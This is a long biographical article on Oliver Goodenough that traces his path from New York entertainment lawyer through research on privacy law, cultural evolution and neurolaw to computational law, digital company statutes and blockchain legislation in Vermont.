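# Oliver Goodenough: from entertainment lawyer to computational law

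## Who is Oliver Goodenough, and what did he do as an entertainment lawyer?

Oliver R. Goodenough is an American lawyer and law professor who works on computational law, the study and practice of stating legal rules in a form that a computer can apply. He joined the faculty of Vermont Law School in 1992 and is also an affiliate of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. Before turning to computational law, he practised entertainment law in New York and then spent years studying the biology and brain science of legal judgment, much of it through the Gruter Institute for Law and Behavioral Research in California.

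Readers today are most likely to come across Oliver Goodenough through "Contract as Automaton", a paper he wrote with Mark Flood on putting a simple financial agreement into computational form. Dartmouth's Thayer School of Engineering, where he is an adjunct professor, describes it as "a foundational study on the link between law and computation", and a 2025 conference biography from Stanford Law School uses nearly the same phrase. Academics usually supply their own biographies, so the phrase is better evidence of Goodenough's view of the paper than of the field's. Other readers will know him as co-author of a trade handbook for the television business, or of a short 1994 report in *Nature*, written with the biologist Richard Dawkins, on chain letters as "mind viruses".

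Goodenough, in *Oliver R. Goodenough*, his curriculum vitae of January 2020, gives these dates for the main posts:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | Associate, Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton, New York |
| 1981–2003 | Associate, partner and then of counsel, Kay Collyer & Boose, New York |
| 1988–1991 | Lecturer in law, University of Pennsylvania |
| From 1992 | Vermont Law School (research professor from 2019) |
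| From 1994 | Research fellow, Gruter Institute |
| 1999–2000 | Visiting research fellow in zoology, University of Cambridge |
| 2003–2006 | Visiting professor in neurology, Charité hospital, Berlin |
| From 2004 | Visiting and then adjunct professor, Thayer School of Engineering, Dartmouth |
| 2008–2014 | Co-director, Law Lab, Harvard University |
| 2013–2018 | Director, Center for Legal Innovation, Vermont Law School |
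| 2013–2014, 2016–2017 | Visiting fellow, Office of Financial Research, US Treasury |
| From 2015 | Affiliated faculty, CodeX |
| From 2018 | Special counsel, Gravel & Shea, Burlington, Vermont |

In 2025, Goodenough held the same academic posts as in 2020. Stanford Law School listed him as a research professor at Vermont, now called Vermont Law and Graduate School, with positions at Dartmouth, CodeX and the Gruter Institute. He was also a co-founder and director of Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence, which applies AI to investment management.

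### The New York practice

Goodenough took a BA at Harvard in 1975 and a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 1978, both with honours. He first worked at Cleary Gottlieb, a large New York firm with a mainly corporate and financial practice. After three years he moved to a firm that was called Fulop & Hardee, then Kay Collyer & Boose, and finally Kay & Boose. He was an associate there until 1986, a partner from 1986 to 1990, and "of counsel" from 1991 to 2003, the usual American title for a lawyer who keeps a tie to a firm without being a partner or an associate.

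A film or play requires many contracts and permissions. Somebody has to buy the screen rights to a book, agree terms with the writer, director and performers, and find out who owns any songs used. If the script deals with real people, a lawyer also reads it line by line for anything that might lead to a claim for libel or invasion of privacy. Insurers generally want this review done before they will cover the production.

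Goodenough lists five credits, without saying what he did on each. The earliest is *КОНЦЕРТ* (1987), the live album from Billy Joel's concerts in the Soviet Union. The other four are the films *Dead Man Walking* (1995), *Hilary and Jackie* (1998) and *Beyond the Sea* (2004), and the Broadway play *Lucky Guy* (2013). All four portray real people. *Dead Man Walking* is based on the memoir of Helen Prejean, a nun who counselled men on death row, and the others portray the cellist Jacqueline du Pré and her sister, the singer Bobby Darin, and the newspaper columnist Mike McAlary. Goodenough had also published "Avoiding Legal Trouble in Preparing Docudramas" in the *New York Law Journal* in November 1989. Four credits are a small sample, and a lawyer's credits rarely cover all of the work, but together with that article they suggest that he specialised in stories about living or recently dead people.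 Such stories give producers the most to worry about under the law of privacy and publicity, which was the subject of his first academic work.

Goodenough's practice also led to a book, *This Business of Television*, a handbook to the industry that he wrote with Howard Blumenthal, a television producer. Billboard Books published it in 1991, and new editions followed in 1998 and 2006. He evidently did not give up his entertainment work when he became an academic. By the 2006 edition he had been a full-time academic for more than a decade, and that same year Oxford University Press published *Law and the Brain*, which he had edited with the neuroscientist Semir Zeki.

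His shorter pieces from these years dealt with current disputes in the industry. In 1989 he wrote about colourisation, the adding of colour to black-and-white films. Directors were protesting against the practice, but American copyright law gave them little protection, since the owner of a film could generally alter it. Continental European law is based on *droit d'auteur*, under which authors keep a personal claim on their work even after selling it. In 1991 France's highest court applied this principle when it sided with the heirs of the director John Huston against a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*. Goodenough discussed the contrast between the two systems in a 1994 article subtitled "Time to See a Bigger Picture". A 1992 article on television over telephone lines shows his early interest in rules that new technology has overtaken. Fibre-optic cable was making such television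 technically possible, but a federal statute of 1984 still barred telephone companies from selling television programmes in their own service areas.

### From the firm to the classroom

Goodenough began teaching while he was still a partner. From 1988 to 1991 he lectured on entertainment law at the University of Pennsylvania, his old law school. He gave up the partnership in 1990, spent time in 1991 as a visitor at the Cambridge law faculty and at Downing College, and became an assistant professor at Vermont in 1992. Vermont made him an associate professor in 1993 and a full professor in 1996. He stayed of counsel to the New York firm for his first eleven years at Vermont, until 2003, and for much of that time he also sat on the Vermont Film Commission.

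In 2019 Goodenough gave up his regular professorship at Vermont Law School for a research post. The school described the change as a commitment to research on legal technology in regulation and finance, and Goodenough welcomed "giving increased priority to the research agenda of legal innovation". He had just handed over leadership of the Center for Legal Innovation, the school's centre on legal technology, and returned to part-time practice with a Burlington firm.

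Goodenough kept teaching entertainment law for longer than this sequence might suggest. In *Oliver R. Goodenough*, an earlier version of the curriculum vitae, Goodenough (2017) still listed it among his current subjects, along with an introduction to "e-lawyering". Vermont Law School's undated faculty profile, also titled *Oliver R. Goodenough*, gives him the newer title of research professor and lists a course in digital drafting instead of the one in entertainment law.

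### Privacy, publicity and the question of culture

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of his or her name, likeness and other marks of identity. It originated in the United States and varies from state to state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, s.46-49* (1995) is the nearest thing to a common statement of it. The institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, and its restatements set out judge-made law as numbered rules, which courts often follow but are not bound by. Under section 46, a claimant must show that someone took the commercial value of the claimant's identity by using a name, likeness or "other indicia of identity" without consent and "for purposes of trade". Advertising is the plainest example. News, fiction and entertainment ordinarily fall outside the right, so a studio can film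 a singer's life without a licence from the singer, though it may need one to put the singer's face on a mug. The hard cases fall in between, such as a 1992 case in which a federal appeals court allowed the game-show hostess Vanna White to sue over an advertisement that didn't use her name or face but showed a robot in a blonde wig turning letters on a board.

From 1992 to 1997, Goodenough wrote about the right of publicity and the older, related right of privacy, mostly for British readers. *The Price of Fame* (Goodenough, 1992) is about the development of the American right of publicity. The *European Intellectual Property Review*, a London journal, published it in two six-page parts in consecutive issues. The subject makes sense for a British audience, since English law had no right of publicity.

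English law had no general right of privacy either, and Goodenough addressed that gap in his next article, "A Right of Privacy in the United Kingdom: Why not the Courts?" (1993). Journalists from the *Sunday Sport* had got into the hospital room where the actor Gorden Kaye was recovering from a head injury and photographed him. Kaye brought a case, but the Court of Appeal held that it could not protect his privacy as such. As Prospect recounted, Lord Justice Glidewell took it as "well known that in English law there is no right to privacy" and looked to Parliament to consider creating one. Goodenough questioned that deference. Judges had made most of American privacy law case by case, and a New York lawyer who had recently spent time in Cambridge could fairly ask what stopped English judges from doing the same. Parliament and the courts both went on to play a part. The Human Rights Act, passed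 in 1998, brought a right to respect for private life into domestic law, and in 2004 the House of Lords relied on that right when it upheld the model Naomi Campbell's claim against the *Daily Mirror* for publishing details of her treatment for drug addiction.

In 1996 he returned to the American rules with "Go Fish: Evaluating the Restatement's Formulation of the Law of Publicity", in the South Carolina Law Review's *Symposium on the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*. Robert Denicola and Harvey Perlman, who had drafted the *Restatement*, wrote the foreword. That year Goodenough also published *Privacy and Publicity*, a 129-page study of the two rights together, with the Intellectual Property Institute in London. His "Retheorizing Privacy and Publicity" appeared in 1997 in the first issue of the *Intellectual Property Quarterly*.

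Scholars disagree about whether the rights of privacy and publicity belong together. On the usual account, privacy protects a person's peace and dignity, ends at death and cannot be sold. Publicity looks more like property, because the holder can license it and, in many states, heirs can inherit it. The conventional history dates the split to 1953, when a federal appeals court recognised a "right of publicity" separate from privacy in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman (2019), in *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn*, rejects that date. She argues that privacy law already protected the interests later covered by the right of publicity, and that the decisive turn towards intellectual property came with a 1977 Supreme Court case about a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire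 act. Goodenough had considered the two rights together in intellectual property journals more than twenty years before Rothman. He promised to "retheorize" them, so he presumably found the existing theory inadequate, but the titles of his works and where they appeared are better evidence of the questions he asked than of his conclusions.

They also give only a faint sign that he was already explaining legal doctrine by behaviour or culture. The 1996 study's full title, *Privacy and Publicity: Society, Doctrine, and the Development of Law*, at least puts society ahead of doctrine. "Development" is in the title of the 1992 article too, but legal historians use the word constantly, and it doesn't imply a theory of why law changes. The dates are more telling, because in the years when he was writing about publicity he was also writing about ideas as things that copy themselves and spread. The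 chain-letter report with Dawkins came out in 1994, a longer article on "mind viruses" and altruism in 1995, and a note on the evolution of culture in 1996. By 1997 he had an article on biology and criminal law in the *Vermont Law Review*. He explicitly linked culture to legal change later, in *Cultural Replication Theory and Law* (Goodenough, 2001), where he asked "Does law itself evolve?" and set out the Darwinian conditions for an answer: descent by copying, variation among the copies, and selection between them.

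His media work also dealt with culture in the more everyday sense. In 1998 he wrote about free trade and Canada's efforts to shield its national culture from American imports. He stated his conclusion in the title of a short 2003 piece on the subject, "Culture and Audiovisual Programming: Too Important for Excessive Protection". A trade lawyer could make that argument without biology. "Why Do Good People Steal Intellectual Property?", a later paper with Gregory Decker, more clearly applies a behavioural scientist's methods to an entertainment lawyer's problem, one familiar to record companies at the time.

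## What did he learn from biology and brain science?

Goodenough came to behavioural science through the Gruter Institute, which made him a research fellow in 1994. Margaret Gruter, a German-born legal scholar, had founded it in 1981. She believed that law rests on evolved human behaviour, and that lawyers could therefore learn from people who study animals and brains. The institute is mostly a network that holds meetings, publishes papers and helps to pay for research. It had 36 other fellows, from places as far apart as Harvard, Germany and India, when the University of Kansas announced that one of its professors had joined, in *KU law professor appointed as Gruter Institute Research Fellow* (2011).

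In the institute's early years, a working group of lawyers and scientists also took up a live court case, "Baby M", in which a surrogate mother in New Jersey refused to hand over the child she had carried. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in 1988 that the surrogacy contract was unenforceable, but left the child with her father. The group's account, posted online decades later as *In the Matter of “Baby M”* (2016), contrasts work on litigation with the "philosopher king" pose of scientists who want to influence legislation.

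Goodenough joined the institute's planning and programming committee in 1997 and became its chair in 2000. He then helped organise most of its annual conferences, usually in Olympic Valley, near Lake Tahoe. The conference titles he lists show his interests moving from evolutionary biology, economics and business in 2000 to "Law, Behavior and the Brain" in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and then to innovation and growth for much of the following decade.

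### Ideas that people copy

Richard Dawkins suggested in 1976 that tunes, phrases and beliefs pass from mind to mind much as genes pass from body to body, and that the ones copied most become common whether or not they benefit their carriers. Chain letters are about the simplest example. A "St Jude" letter promises luck to anyone who posts copies within a few days and describes the misfortunes of people who didn't. It can spread even if nothing in it is true, as long as it persuades enough readers to copy it, which is why Dawkins and Goodenough could call it a "mind virus" in their 1994 report in *Nature*.

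The comparison with biology held up well for chain letters. In 2003 the computer scientists Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma compared 33 versions of one letter and worked out their family tree with a method they also applied to genomes. People had garbled names and sums of money while copying the letter, and later copies carried the same mistakes.

Goodenough's next paper, "Mind Viruses: Culture, Evolution and the Puzzle of Altruism" (1995), applied the idea to a harder problem, which was why people make sacrifices for strangers. Natural selection should work against such people, since their sacrifices harm them while helping somebody else's genes. Cultural copying offers an explanation, because a rule such as "help those in need, and teach others to do so" can spread by teaching even if it leaves each person who follows it slightly worse off.

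Law looks like a promising place to apply this, because judges copy from earlier judges and cite what they copy. American courts, for example, borrowed the right of publicity from one another, altered it, and later chose among the versions. In a 2011 article on comparative law, Goodenough argued for an evolutionary theory of how doctrines and whole legal systems develop, as an improvement on the view that "stuff happens".

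It is less clear whether such a theory explains much. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has objected that people seldom copy ideas exactly, and instead rebuild them from hints, using what they already know. This objection is weaker for written law, but there is another. A judge usually adopts a doctrine because it seems right or suits the case, and calling that "selection" adds little unless the theory also predicts which doctrines judges will find attractive. Goodenough seems to have seen the difficulty, because he subtitled a 2006 article on cultural replication in law "Proximate Mechanisms Make a Difference". In biology, a proximate mechanism is what directly produces a behaviour, as opposed to the evolutionary reason for it, and in law that mechanism is in people's minds.

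### Looking for law in the brain

By then he had spent several years on brain imaging. Applying a statute and feeling that something is unjust seem to be different activities, and Goodenough worked with three neuroscientists, Johannes Schultz, Richard Frackowiak and Chris Frith, on whether a scanner might show that they use different parts of the brain. They presented the work, *Cortical regions associated with the sense of justice and legal rules* (Schultz, Goodenough and colleagues, 2001), as a poster at a brain-mapping conference in Brighton, and the journal *NeuroImage* printed an abstract. Goodenough also wrote about the subject for lawyers in *Jurimetrics*, after winning that journal's research award in 2000. Posters and abstracts get much less scrutiny than full papers, so this one is weak evidence about which parts of the brain are involved in legal thought.

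In 2004 Goodenough and Kristin Prehn, a psychologist in Berlin, reviewed scans and studies of brain injuries that had linked moral judgment to a group of brain regions, some of them important for emotion. Their paper appeared in an issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* that Goodenough and Semir Zeki introduced, and that later became their book *Law and the Brain*. Goodenough and Prehn accepted that emotion and intuition matter, but proposed that legal judgment can use more kinds of information, and more ways of processing it, than the quick moral reactions scientists had studied until then. This was a hypothesis, and the experiment that followed tested something narrower.

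Prehn, Wartenburger and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in moral judgment competence influence neural correlates of socio-normative judgments*, scanned the brains of 23 women in Berlin while they read pairs of short sentences. Goodenough was one of the eight authors, and the Gruter Institute was among the funders. One pair began "A uses public transportation" and continued with either "He smashes the window" or "He looks out of the window", and the women pressed a button to show whether the man had broken a social norm. In the comparison task, they looked for grammatical errors, as in "He order a starter". Both tasks involve applying a rule, so a difference in brain activity between them should have more to do with the kind of rule than with applying one. Each task had 48 pairs, half with a violation, and the team left out bodily harm to keep strong emotion from distorting the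 comparison.

After the scan, the women took a test of "moral judgment competence", in which they rated arguments on both sides of two dilemmas, one of them about a doctor who helps a dying patient end her life. People score high if they give similar ratings to arguments of similar quality, even those that go against their own opinion, and low if they favor whatever supports their side. Scores can approach 100, and in this group they ranged from about 6 to 63.

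Judging norms produced more activity than judging grammar in several regions that earlier studies had linked to moral thought, including parts of the lower frontal lobe and the tips of the temporal lobes. The new finding was that women with lower scores used the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more when they judged norms (a correlation of −0.45), but not when they judged grammar. This area, at the side of the front of the brain, helps people apply rules and control their impulses. The lower scorers were no slower and made no more mistakes. Prehn and colleagues concluded that these women probably had to apply their knowledge of rules more deliberately.

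That reading is reasonable, but the result is fragile. With 23 people, a correlation of −0.45 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.05 (almost no relationship) to about −0.73 (a strong one). The team also chose the region because its activity tracked the scores, which tends to exaggerate the correlation. Two other regions showed a difference only when the team split the women into high and low scorers, and showed no significant correlation otherwise. Prehn and colleagues acknowledged that the task was very easy, that "low" meant low only for this fairly high-scoring group, and that nobody knew how the test related to general intelligence.

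This kind of scan, functional MRI, also has a more general limit. It tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, so it can show that a region is more active in one task than in another. It can't show by itself that the task needs the region, or which of the region's many functions is involved. Interfering with the brain gives better evidence of cause. In a 2006 experiment that the Berlin team cited, magnetic pulses that disrupted the same right-hand area made people more willing to accept unfair offers of money, although they still judged the offers unfair. Neither experiment had anybody apply a law, so they did little to answer the question of 2001.

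### Values and incentives

Goodenough's work on markets relied less on brain scans. From 2005 to 2008 he was co-principal investigator of "Free Enterprise: Values in Action", a Gruter Institute project with $740,000 from the John Templeton Foundation. The project led to *Moral Markets*, a 2008 book edited by the neuroeconomist Paul Zak. Its contributors included Goodenough, the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith and the primatologist Sarah Brosnan.

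In his chapter "Values, Mechanism Design, and Fairness", Goodenough argued that economists spend too much effort on how markets allocate goods and too little on what makes ownership and exchange stable. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who follow their own interests produce a desired result. Economists usually put those rules outside the person, in auctions, contracts or fines, but Goodenough also included people's values. He defined these as "non-situational commitments to particular principles of character and action", meaning that a person keeps them even when breaking them would benefit that person.

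A made-up example, not taken from the chapter, shows how the two can do the same job. A seller has a lamp that is worth $40 to her and $100 to a buyer in another town. They agree on $70, and she has to post the lamp and he has to post the cash before either sees what the other has done.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends the lamp** | Seller +30, buyer +30 | Seller −40, buyer +100 |
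| **Seller keeps the lamp** | Seller +70, buyer −70 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |

The seller is $40 better off keeping the lamp, and the buyer is $70 better off keeping his money, whatever the other does. If both think only of the money, they don't trade, and they lose the $60 gain they could have shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a court reliably imposes an $80 penalty on anyone who cheats. Neither trader gains by cheating any more, so they post both the lamp and the cash. A conscience can have the same effect. If each would give up $80 to avoid feeling guilty about cheating, they trade honestly without a court. If each would give up only $50, a $30 penalty is enough to make up the difference.

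The penalty can backfire if it weakens the conscience. In a study of Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents came late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy. If a $30 penalty cuts the buyer's conscience from $50 to $10, the two total only $40, so he keeps his $70. Goodenough called the combination of institutions, emotions and law "a Goldilocks problem for mechanism design" in the title of a 2009 article, and the lamp example shows why the amount of each might matter.

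Another weakness of values as a mechanism is that other people can't see them. A seller with an $80 conscience will send the lamp even to a cheat and lose $40, so she needs some way to tell honest buyers from the rest. Goodenough had also been working on this problem, in a 2002 chapter on law and the biology of commitment and a 2004 Harvard roundtable on honest signalling and trust on the internet.

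His chapter also gave fairness two parts. Nobody should be forced into a trade, and both sides must see the split of the gains as fair. At a price of $98 the buyer would still gain $2, but many people would refuse out of annoyance, and the seller would lose her $58 gain. Its thesis was that free enterprise, when it succeeds, "is values in action". Goodenough was evidently willing to argue the other side, since he spoke against the motion in an April 2007 London debate called "Markets are Moral".

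### Teaching judges, and the case against neurolaw

Neurolaw applies brain science to law and studies how the brain makes legal and moral judgments. The largest American effort in the field began in 2007, when the MacArthur Foundation gave $10 million to the University of California at Santa Barbara for a Law and Neuroscience Project. Goodenough helped prepare the project's proposal and co-directed its education and outreach programme, for which the Gruter Institute administered $675,000. From 2012 to 2014 he was senior director of education and outreach for the successor network at Vanderbilt University.

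The job was largely teaching judges. Goodenough lists seminars for federal judges at Stanford, for state judges in New Hampshire, Nashville and Chicago, and for a county court in Phoenix, along with sessions for prosecutors, probation officers and Vermont legislators. He had already been running law and biology seminars for federal judges with the political scientist Roger Masters since 1996. He called his talk at the 1997 seminar "Biology and Law: What It Is and What It Isn't".

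Judges had good reason to want that distinction, since some scientists were making very large claims. Dawkins wrote that a mechanistic view of the nervous system makes "nonsense of the very idea of responsibility". The psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen were more careful. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), they argued that brain science would leave the law's existing assumptions intact but change people's intuitions about free will, and so move criminal law away from retribution.

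The legal scholar Stephen Morse, a co-director of the MacArthur project, made the best-known objection. He diagnosed a "brain overclaim syndrome" in people who expect scans to settle legal questions. "Brains are not responsible. Acting people are," he wrote. Suppose a lawyer wants to spare teenagers the death penalty because their brains have not finished developing. Morse thinks the relevant question is whether teenagers behave and reason differently from adults. The law can take account of such a difference without a scan, and a scan is irrelevant if there is no difference. Bigenwald and Chambon (2019), in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, trace the argument to David Hume's point that facts alone do not establish what ought to be done. They add that legal responsibility depends on what a person intended and understood, and on what a society chooses to demand, so finding an earlier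 cause in the brain does not remove it.

This objection is right about the large claims, but it leaves some room for brain evidence in particular cases. Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, point out that all behaviour has some basis in the brain, so finding one does not by itself excuse anyone. Neural evidence can help when there are already independent signs that a person had lost control and a scan then finds a fault that would explain it. Doctors reported in 2003 that a Virginia schoolteacher with no history of paedophilic urges had developed them while a tumour was growing in his frontal lobe. The urges went away when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew.

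Goodenough gave his own reply in "Responsibility and Punishment: Whose Mind?", at the end of the same 2004 journal issue. He agreed with the scientists that the law's tests of mental incapacity rest on bad psychology, but he thought that both the tests and their critics focused on the offender's mind when they should focus on the punisher's. The threat of punishment deters people only if they expect someone to carry it out, and a punisher who accepts every plausible excuse encourages people to offer more of them. A group can therefore benefit from having punishers who treat most wrongdoers as free to choose, whether or not they were. On this account, some of the law's odd assumptions about offenders make sense as part of a strategy of punishment, and the common belief that other people have free will may make sense for the same reason.

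This is a more interesting answer than another appeal to brain scans, and it shares his work on markets' concern with incentives. But it doesn't answer Hume's objection. If a habit of blaming people deters crime, that may explain why the habit has lasted, but a critic can still ask whether it is right to punish someone who could not have acted otherwise. It is also a claim about how punishers think, which would need its own evidence. Goodenough returned to the subject in a 2011 talk on the "strategies and brains of punishers". The Berlin experiment provides little evidence about punishers, because its volunteers only judged whether smashing a train window was wrong and didn't decide what should happen to the man who did it.

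## How did he turn to legal technology, and what did he do with it in Vermont?

Goodenough came to legal technology much as he had come to biology, through the Gruter Institute. In 2007 he became a faculty fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. By early 2008 he and John Clippinger, a Berkman researcher, had chaired a workshop on "digital institutions" for the two organisations. In notes preserved on Blogs.Harvard, Urs Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar who spoke there, defined an institution as a set of rules plus some way of enforcing them. Wikipedia and eBay both fit this definition. Wikipedia's users hold one another to a rule of neutral writing. Two strangers trading a $70 lamp on eBay can't judge each other's consciences, and going to court would be too slow and expensive. eBay got people to trade anyway by publishing sellers' ratings, so that a seller who cheats loses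 later customers. Goodenough's chapter on markets had addressed the same problem, with law and conscience in the role that software partly fills on eBay.

### The Law Lab

In February 2008 the Gruter Institute held a conference at Stanford on legal institutions and entrepreneurship. Goodenough was a co-organiser and moderator, and the Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City charity that supports entrepreneurs, gave about $50,000. Gasser proposed a "legal lab" there, modelled on MIT's Media Lab, that would try out new legal arrangements, perhaps in virtual worlds such as Second Life. He wrote afterwards in *How Can Law Foster Innovative Entrepreneurship?* that he had been working on the idea with Berkman colleagues for some months, and that Goodenough was among those who would help with a proposal. The plan was not originally Goodenough's, but he helped to get it funded. Kauffman gave Harvard $2.8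 million from July 2008 to the end of 2010 for what became the Law Lab, which Goodenough and Clippinger ran.

According to the Berkman Center's *Law Lab* page, the lab's mission was to "investigate and harness" the "evolutionary, social, psychological, neurological and economic" forces that shape law and social norms. That could almost describe the Gruter Institute, but the Law Lab also planned to build websites for experiments on cooperation and open-source software for "digital institutions" in which people could do business.

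Most of the lab's recorded work consists of talks. The Berkman Center lists 24 items for the lab between February 2009 and December 2010: 16 talks, six podcasts, a series of workshops on cloud computing, and a prototype wiki of Senegalese and other West African law. Many of the speakers would have fit in at Olympic Valley. One discussed why Martu women in Australia hunt together when they seem to gain nothing by it, and another discussed religious ritual as a signal of commitment. But Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, spoke on "The End of Lawyers?", and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that legal infrastructure no longer suited the economy.

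The project closest to Goodenough's later work, mentioned in his Stanford Law School profile, was to automate the operating agreements of limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC is a common American form for small businesses. Its owners, called members, normally risk only what they put in, and have wide freedom to set their own rules in an operating agreement, such as who contributes what, how members vote and how someone leaves.

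A program can ask a company's founders questions and assemble a document from their answers. A more ambitious program also applies the rules once the company is running. Suppose three members own 50, 30 and 20 percent, and any loan above $10,000 needs the votes of 60 percent. With a paper agreement, somebody has to remember the clause and count the votes. Software that holds the same rule can collect the votes and block an approval from the largest owner alone. Goodenough worked on both kinds of automation, with a chapter called "Digital Firm Formation" in a 2011 Kauffman book and a $30,000 Google grant in 2013 for research on automating governance.

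By Goodenough's account, Kauffman added $200,000 in 2012 so that the lab could finish its projects. The lab may have mattered most as an example to other law schools. A post on the blog Computational Legal Studies called it "the first law laboratory ever created", to the writer's knowledge, and listed others that had opened at Michigan State and Northeastern in 2012.

### Companies without paper

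Goodenough began drafting company law for Vermont before the Law Lab existed. He was the principal author of a 2004 statute on "foreign law" limited liability companies and a "collaborating author" of the state's digital company law of 2008. According to notes in UniCourt's *Chapter 1. General Provisions*, parts of the 2008 law took effect on June 6, less than a month before the Harvard grant began.

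The aim was to let people form and run a company without meeting in person or keeping paper records. The state explained on the Vermont Secretary of State's *Corporations Division* page that members could settle almost all their internal arrangements in a digital operating agreement. The drafters made this possible largely through definitions. The Vermont General Assembly's current LLC statute allows an operating agreement in "any tangible or electronic medium". A meeting can be any structured communication, in person or electronic, and participants can take part at the same time or "sequentially". Members in Burlington, Berlin and Seoul can therefore hold a valid meeting by exchanging messages over three days, without anyone having to join in the middle of the night.

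Legislators passed these changes in a bill on miscellaneous taxes. In *Online Collaboration Goes Legit*, David Bollier called the law "little-noticed" and thought it had "enormous implications" for online communities, which could now become legal persons. Both Bollier and the business magazine CFO credited David Johnson of New York Law School with a leading part. Johnson headed a Virtual Company Project and had lobbied Vermont for the change. That fits Goodenough's description of himself as one collaborator.

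Vermont hoped to become the "Delaware of the Net". Delaware earns a large income from companies that register there but do business elsewhere, and Vermont soon copied this approach. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Digital business entity franchise tax* (2009), which is still in the state code, a qualifying digital business can choose to pay an annual tax based on either its assets or its authorised shares. The asset-based tax is 0.02 percent, with a minimum of $250 and a maximum of $500,000, so a company with $3 million in assets owes $600.

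Goodenough and Zeba Khan were too hopeful when they told HuffPost readers in 2010 that with Vermont's new laws "starting a company may never be the same again." There is little evidence that founders came to Vermont for its digital rules. The number of LLCs on the state's register doesn't show how many did, because any LLC may keep its agreement electronically. Other states' laws were also not far behind. Delaware had allowed corporations to hold shareholder meetings entirely online since 2000, and LLC statutes generally let members decide how, or whether, to meet. Vermont made explicit what a careful lawyer could often arrange elsewhere, which is useful but a weak reason to move a company.

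The extension to nonprofits came in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Vermont recovery and reinvestment act of 2010* (2010), a stimulus law that also dealt with dairy farms, broadband and a closed bridge. The act lets a nonprofit keep its bylaws in electronic form, send electronic notices to members who have authorised them, and accept an electronic message as written consent. Directors meeting at a distance previously had to be able to "hear" each other, but the act changed this to "communicate with", which allows typed discussion. It also lets business corporations keep electronic bylaws. Goodenough then advised Nevada's secretary of state on a 2011 act about business associations.

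### Teaching lawyers to use software

Vermont Law School set up the Center for Legal Innovation in 2013. Goodenough gives his title there as director, but a 2018 conference biography from Stanford Law School calls him co-director in the heading and director in the text. Press reports that year also used "co-director", so he probably shared the post for at least part of the time. It is unclear how long the centre outlasted his directorship.

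The centre worked on a much smaller scale than the Law Lab. He lists two Kauffman grants for Vermont in those years. One was $75,000, shared with the Gruter Institute, for a 2015 "Legithon" (judging by its name, a legal hackathon). The other was $22,000 for work on a standard way of writing legal rules as code. The centre probably had the most influence on the state legislature, which was an hour's drive away and had few experts of its own on financial technology.

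The centre also gave Goodenough a base for an argument about legal education that he had been making since at least 2012, when he and Marc Lauritsen edited *Educating the Digital Lawyer*. He set out the argument at length in "Developing an e-Curriculum", a 2013 article in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*, and gave a talk on it at Harvard that July. In its announcement of the talk, the Berkman Center claimed that legal technology "is reshaping practice" and "needs to reshape law schools as well".

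The announcement also mentions "the current crisis in law". After the financial crisis, large firms hired fewer graduates, and the number of applicants to American law schools fell by about a third between 2010 and 2013. Meanwhile, online companies were selling wills and incorporation papers for a fraction of a lawyer's fee. Goodenough thought that graduates should know how to build and manage such services. In 2014 he argued that law firms should treat technology as "a practice not a cost center", meaning something to sell.

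Building even a simple program teaches a law student something more durable than how to use a particular product. To write an online questionnaire for new LLCs, a student has to find every condition in the rules, decide what happens if there is only one member or if two members are deadlocked, and notice which situations the statute doesn't cover. Knowledge of a product can date quickly because software changes so fast, and a student who learned a particular document program in 2013 might never have seen it in a law office. The American Bar Association had also begun to move toward Goodenough's view in 2012, when it added to its model guidance that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

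Goodenough defended lawyers' jobs, but he also asked whether the JD, the standard American law degree, keeps legal help expensive. In January 2016 he organised a session at the law schools' annual meeting called "Barriers to Low-Cost Legal Services: Are JDs a Problem?" Later that year he published "Open the Legal Marketplace" with Eddie Hartman, a co-founder of the online legal service LegalZoom. There is some tension between questioning the degree and telling students to invest in one. The two are compatible only if technology creates enough new work for people with legal training, which was still a hope in the mid-2010s.

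### Blockchain in Vermont law

A blockchain is a shared record with copies on many computers. Each new block of entries carries a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without being noticed. Goodenough, quoted by VTDigger (2018), called it "a really good way of keeping a record".

In 2015 the Vermont legislature asked for a study of whether the state should use blockchain. Goodenough served on the study committee, and the Center for Legal Innovation advised the three state offices that compiled the report. The report came out in January 2016, when enthusiasm for blockchain was high, but it was much more cautious. According to Vermont Law School, the committee found that for the state's own records, the "costs and challenges" of blockchain outweighed "the identifiable benefits". Blockchain is most useful where people have no record-keeper they all trust,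 and Vermont towns already have clerks to fill that role.

The committee did attach a possible model for a statute giving blockchain records legal recognition, and the legislature adopted an amended version in 2016. The law makes it easier to use such records as evidence. Normally a party who offers a document in court has to show that it is what it appears to be. Under the Vermont law, a party can introduce a blockchain record with a sworn statement from a qualified person, and the court presumes that the recorded date is right unless the other side produces evidence against it. The court doesn't presume that the contents are true. If somebody registers a forged deed on March 3, the blockchain record helps prove that the file existed that day, but not that the deed is genuine.

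Goodenough had a larger part in the next round, as principal author of a financial technology report that the centre delivered to the legislature in December 2017 after consulting the state's financial regulator, its commerce agency and the attorney general. Senator Alison Clarkson then sponsored S.269, a bill that Vermont Law School presented as taking up the report's recommendations. It became law in 2018 and created the blockchain-based limited liability company.

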